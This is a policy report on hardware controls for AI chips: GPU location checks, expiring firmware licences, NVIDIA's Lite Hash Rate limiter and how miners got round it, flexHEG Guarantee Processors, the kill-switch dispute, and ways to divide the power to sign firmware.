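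In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, questioned whether chip tracking was possible, calling the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said NVIDIA's staff had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays this account from MIT Technology Review and notes that NVIDIA put nothing in writing.

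NVIDIA announced a monitoring tool called Fleet Intelligence in December 2025, but would not say at the time whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out GPUs) outside the US to use the tool, as Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs and uses data from the servers together with communication delays.

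NVIDIA is requiring overseas customers to install a tool that locates their GPUs, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技 in *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026). The site reports that NVIDIA gave no start date, didn't make clear whether the rule covers equipment already installed, and will continue to inspect customers' sites. The tool is neither a built-in satellite tracker nor a remote off switch. Regulators should ask NVIDIA whether the GPU signs each timed reply, because an owner can falsify ordinary server data.

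Inspections still matter. Huang told the senators that NVIDIA stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore company under US scrutiny, after visits to its data centres. Mollman reports that Megaspeed had seemed reluctant to let NVIDIA's staff examine some of the equipment. A location check on each GPU would have given NVIDIA firmer evidence than an impression. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes another case, in which Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. A location check wouldn't have helped there, because the chips were Huawei's own designs and so no US company wrote their firmware.

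### Licences that expire

Petrie and Aarne suggest firmware that lets a chip keep working only if the manufacturer or a regulator occasionally renews its licence. The regulator could wait to renew the licence until auditors had seen evidence that the owner was keeping to an agreement.

The regulator would sign a short message containing the chip's identity, a serial number and an amount of permitted use. The GPU's security firmware would check the signature, count down the remaining use and refuse new work at zero. The count must be stored where the owner can't rewrite it, or the owner could copy a flash chip's contents on the first day and restore them every month to reset the count.

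The length of the licence is a compromise between stopping smuggled chips quickly and keeping legal ones running during outages. With 30-day licences, a smuggled chip could run for up to a month. If an operator with 100,000 GPUs renews each licence on its last day, a three-day outage of the licensing service would stop about 10,000 of them. Renewing each licence halfway through its term would let the whole fleet survive a 15-day outage. One-day licences would stop smuggled chips sooner, but any outage longer than a day would stop the whole fleet.

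Chips already in use are the hardest case. An H100 will keep running its current firmware until its owner installs an update, so a new rule has no effect before then. The manufacturer could include the rule in an update that owners need for other reasons, but owners might then delay security fixes to avoid it. An owner could also attack the licence check, for instance with the voltage glitches described earlier. Unlike an intruder, the owner can spend months on this without hiding.

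### Lite Hash Rate, an earlier attempt

NVIDIA has tried to restrict what customers do with its chips before. In February 2021, it released the GeForce RTX 3060, a gaming card, with a limiter that halved its speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners had been buying so many cards that gamers couldn't get them. NVIDIA soon extended the limiter to other cards under the name Lite Hash Rate.

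The driver looked for the characteristic pattern of Ethereum mining and slowed the GPU when it found it. To stop people from simply editing the driver, NVIDIA had the driver, the GPU and the VBIOS check one another through what it called a "secure handshake". The limiter lasted about 14 months:

- In March 2021, NVIDIA accidentally published a driver for developers that switched the limiter off on some RTX 3060 systems. It withdrew the driver, but people had already copied it.
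- In August 2021, mining software recovered about 70% of the full speed by changing how it used the card. Other programs later mined a second currency with the capacity that the limiter left idle.
- In February 2022, the Lapsus$ group that stole NVIDIA's certificates also demanded firmware that removed the limiter.
- In May 2022, the company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most of the cards.

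Ethereum abandoned mining that September, and a driver released in October apparently dropped the limiter.

Nobody publicly broke the VBIOS signature. The first failure was NVIDIA's own mistake, a genuinely signed driver that lacked the restriction. The later ones happened because the limiter had to recognise mining, and miners could change how their work looked. Enforcing a rule against training large AI models would be harder still, because training consists largely of matrix multiplication, as do many scientific simulations and the everyday running of models. Location checks and simple licences don't have this weakness because they don't need to recognise the type of work.

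Data-centre chips have some advantages over gaming cards. A dedicated processor checks their firmware, attestation can show a verifier which version is running, and the manufacturer can put conditions in its contracts with a few large buyers. But attackers have far more to gain. Miners wanted to double the income from a card that cost a few hundred dollars, whereas a state might want unrestricted use of 50,000 GPUs that cost $30,000 each.

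### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Petrie and Aarne want to take such rules out of the manufacturer's closed firmware. The British research funding agency ARIA commissioned their proposal, flexHEG, which would add an open-source "Guarantee Processor" to each accelerator. The processor would monitor the accelerator's work, check it against agreed rules and be able to report the result without revealing the model. A secure enclosure would protect the hardware from tampering.

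The governments that signed a treaty could be the group that has to approve each change to the rules, and an update could change who has to approve the next one.

Suppose a treaty limits any training run to 10^26 operations. If each accelerator performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10,000 of them would reach the limit in about 289 days. No single processor could detect this from its own count, which would cover only a ten-thousandth of the work. The Guarantee Processors therefore have to identify one another and add up their counts over connections that the owner can't falsify. Otherwise the owner could present one large run as a hundred small ones.

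The proposal's most secure option would be a Guarantee Processor on the accelerator chip, but this needs the manufacturer's help. Another company could instead replace a part such as the network card, which carries data between accelerators and could block it. Changing the firmware on existing parts would be quickest, but this relies on whatever security those parts already have, and outsiders can't easily audit firmware on a closed chip.

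An owner with physical access would attack the connection between the Guarantee Processor and the accelerator. If a separate card reads the accelerator's memory, the owner could falsify the data in transit. NVIDIA's confidential computing, which protects the owner's secrets, currently blocks such reads, making it harder to check the owner's promises. Someone could also divert accelerators before the Guarantee Processor is installed.

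Petrie and Aarne consider an extra cost of 1–2% acceptable in normal conditions, about 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with high-level political support. On a $400,000 server, that is $4,000–$8,000, about $20,000, and $80,000.

Time is a bigger obstacle than money. Manufacturers would need an estimated one to four years to add the hardware to all leading designs, and waiting for older chips to become obsolete brings the total to 3.7 to 7.9 years. Work that began in January 2027 would therefore finish between late 2030 and late 2034. This delay is the best argument for firmware rules as a stopgap. During some of that time, they could restrain companies that would rather comply than risk losing their supply of chips, but they shouldn't be the only safeguard against a state with a laboratory.

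### The argument over kill switches

NVIDIA set out its position in an August 2025 post by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Reber argued that deliberately building in a way to control a chip remotely creates a weakness that hackers and hostile governments will eventually exploit, and that it would damage trust in US technology. The post cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US encryption chip that gave the government a copy of the keys. In 1994, the researcher Matt Blaze found a way for users to defeat that feature, and the government later abandoned the chip.

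Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that it doesn't require kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause saying the bill may not be read as requiring a mechanism that hinders a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group overstates the clause by describing it as a prohibition, because manufacturers would still be free to add a kill switch.

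Critics also object to location checks themselves. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that the required features could compromise the systems that use the chips. This risk seems overstated for a simple ping, because the GPU's firmware already signs a verifier's random number and the added code can run as ordinary server software. However, the checks do show a landmark's operator where chips are and when they are running, which some owners will reasonably want to keep private.

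NVIDIA's argument is much stronger against remote shutdown. Anyone who stole the key that authorises shutdown commands could stop every GPU that obeys them, and the 2023 attack on 600,000 routers shows that some attackers want to disable devices on a large scale. An expiring licence can also disable a chip if the licensing service goes down, and so can an enclosure that destroys the chip when it detects tampering. Of the three proposals, only the location check fits comfortably with NVIDIA's stated principles, and the company has now partly adopted it.

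On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain possible back doors in the H20, a slower GPU that NVIDIA designed to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features and claims by US experts that the technology was ready. NVIDIA denied that its chips had back doors, and there is no public evidence that the H20 has one.

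The question was reasonable because the H20's firmware is closed, which leaves NVIDIA no public way to prove its denial. It also suited a government that wants companies to buy Chinese chips. No finding from the inquiry is publicly known, and China has since focused mainly on purchases rather than firmware standards. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the authorities had told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. When the US Senate moved to add the chip bills to the defence bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced the plan as a threat to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

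### Who can make the manufacturer sign

The dispute usually concerns the features a chip has when it is sold, but these matter less because a firmware update can add others later. A GPU sold without a kill switch will accept one in an update that NVIDIA has signed, and so will every other GPU of the same model. Whoever controls the signing key, or can compel the company that does, can change what the chips do.

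In February 2016, the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write and sign software that would remove the limits on guessing the passcode of a dead attacker's iPhone. Only Apple could do this, because the phone accepted only software with Apple's signature. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case the next month after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never settled whether such an order is lawful.

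Chinese companies are in at least as weak a position. A 2017 law requires organisations in China to assist state intelligence work, so a foreign buyer of Huawei's Ascend accelerators has the same worry about Huawei's signing key that Beijing has about NVIDIA's.

Signing firmware doesn't install it, however. An owner who controls the update process can refuse a new version, and a data centre with no outside connection can't receive one automatically. The power to sign firmware therefore gives the most control over chips that haven't shipped yet and over owners who install updates automatically. A government could also ask the manufacturer for a special version for one customer. Attestation wouldn't expose it, because the manufacturer also signs the reference values.

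### Dividing the power to sign

A chip could require three out of five organisations to sign its firmware. Suppose each has a 2% chance in a given year of signing something hostile, through theft or compulsion. Requiring three signatures reduces the yearly risk from one in 50 with a single signatory to about one in 13,000, assuming the risks are independent. They are not independent if three of the organisations are in the same country, because one government can order all three to sign.

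Requiring all five signatures would be safer against hostile updates but slower in an emergency. If each organisation has a 95% chance of responding within a day, all five respond in that time only 77% of the time, while at least three respond 99.9% of the time. The problem is worse between two rivals, because each can veto the other's security fixes. The signatories also have to know what they are signing, so they need the source code and a reproducible build.

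This remedy works best in new chips. Caliptra can already require the buyer's signature too, but nobody can change the H100's boot ROM to require a second signature.

**Public logs.** The manufacturer could publish the hash of every release in a log that anyone can read, and verifiers could reject firmware that isn't in it. Google does something like this for the system software of its Pixel phones. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value remains. In a log with a million entries, a verifier needs only 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256, to confirm that a given entry is present. Independent witnesses have to check that all customers see the same final value, or the manufacturer could show them different logs.

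A log can't stop a hostile release, but it makes a secret version for one customer difficult to hide. If the firmware is closed, the log would show that an unusual version exists but not what it does. A government could avoid detection by ordering the manufacturer to put malicious code into the ordinary release, but its own companies would then be running it too.

**Open designs.** Publishing the firmware and circuit designs is the most direct answer to suspicions of a back door, because both governments can read them. They would still need to check that the chips in the servers match the published design. They could test a sample, as with delivered servers, but examining a chip probably destroys it. If 1% of the chips in a large delivery had been tampered with, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. At $30,000 per chip, taking apart that sample would cost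 about $9 million. Governments could afford that, but a laboratory may still miss a small change among tens of billions of transistors.

**Inspection by both sides.** Britain tried one-sided inspection with Huawei's telephone network equipment. From 2010, a centre in Banbury, which Huawei paid for and British intelligence officials helped to oversee, examined the company's source code. Its oversight board reported in 2018 and 2019 that it could give only limited assurance, partly because the centre couldn't confirm that British networks were running the code it had examined. The board found many serious engineering defects and didn't attribute them to the Chinese state, but the inspections didn't firmly establish whether any were deliberate.

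An agreement between rivals could improve on this by requiring both sides to reproduce each build before either signed it. For the hardware, they could borrow a method from nuclear arms control. The supplier would deliver more Guarantee Processors than needed, and the other side would pick some at random to take apart and others to install. A supplier that altered many of them would probably be caught, because it couldn't know which ones the other side would open. Both sides would have to guard the installed processors, since either might try to swap them.
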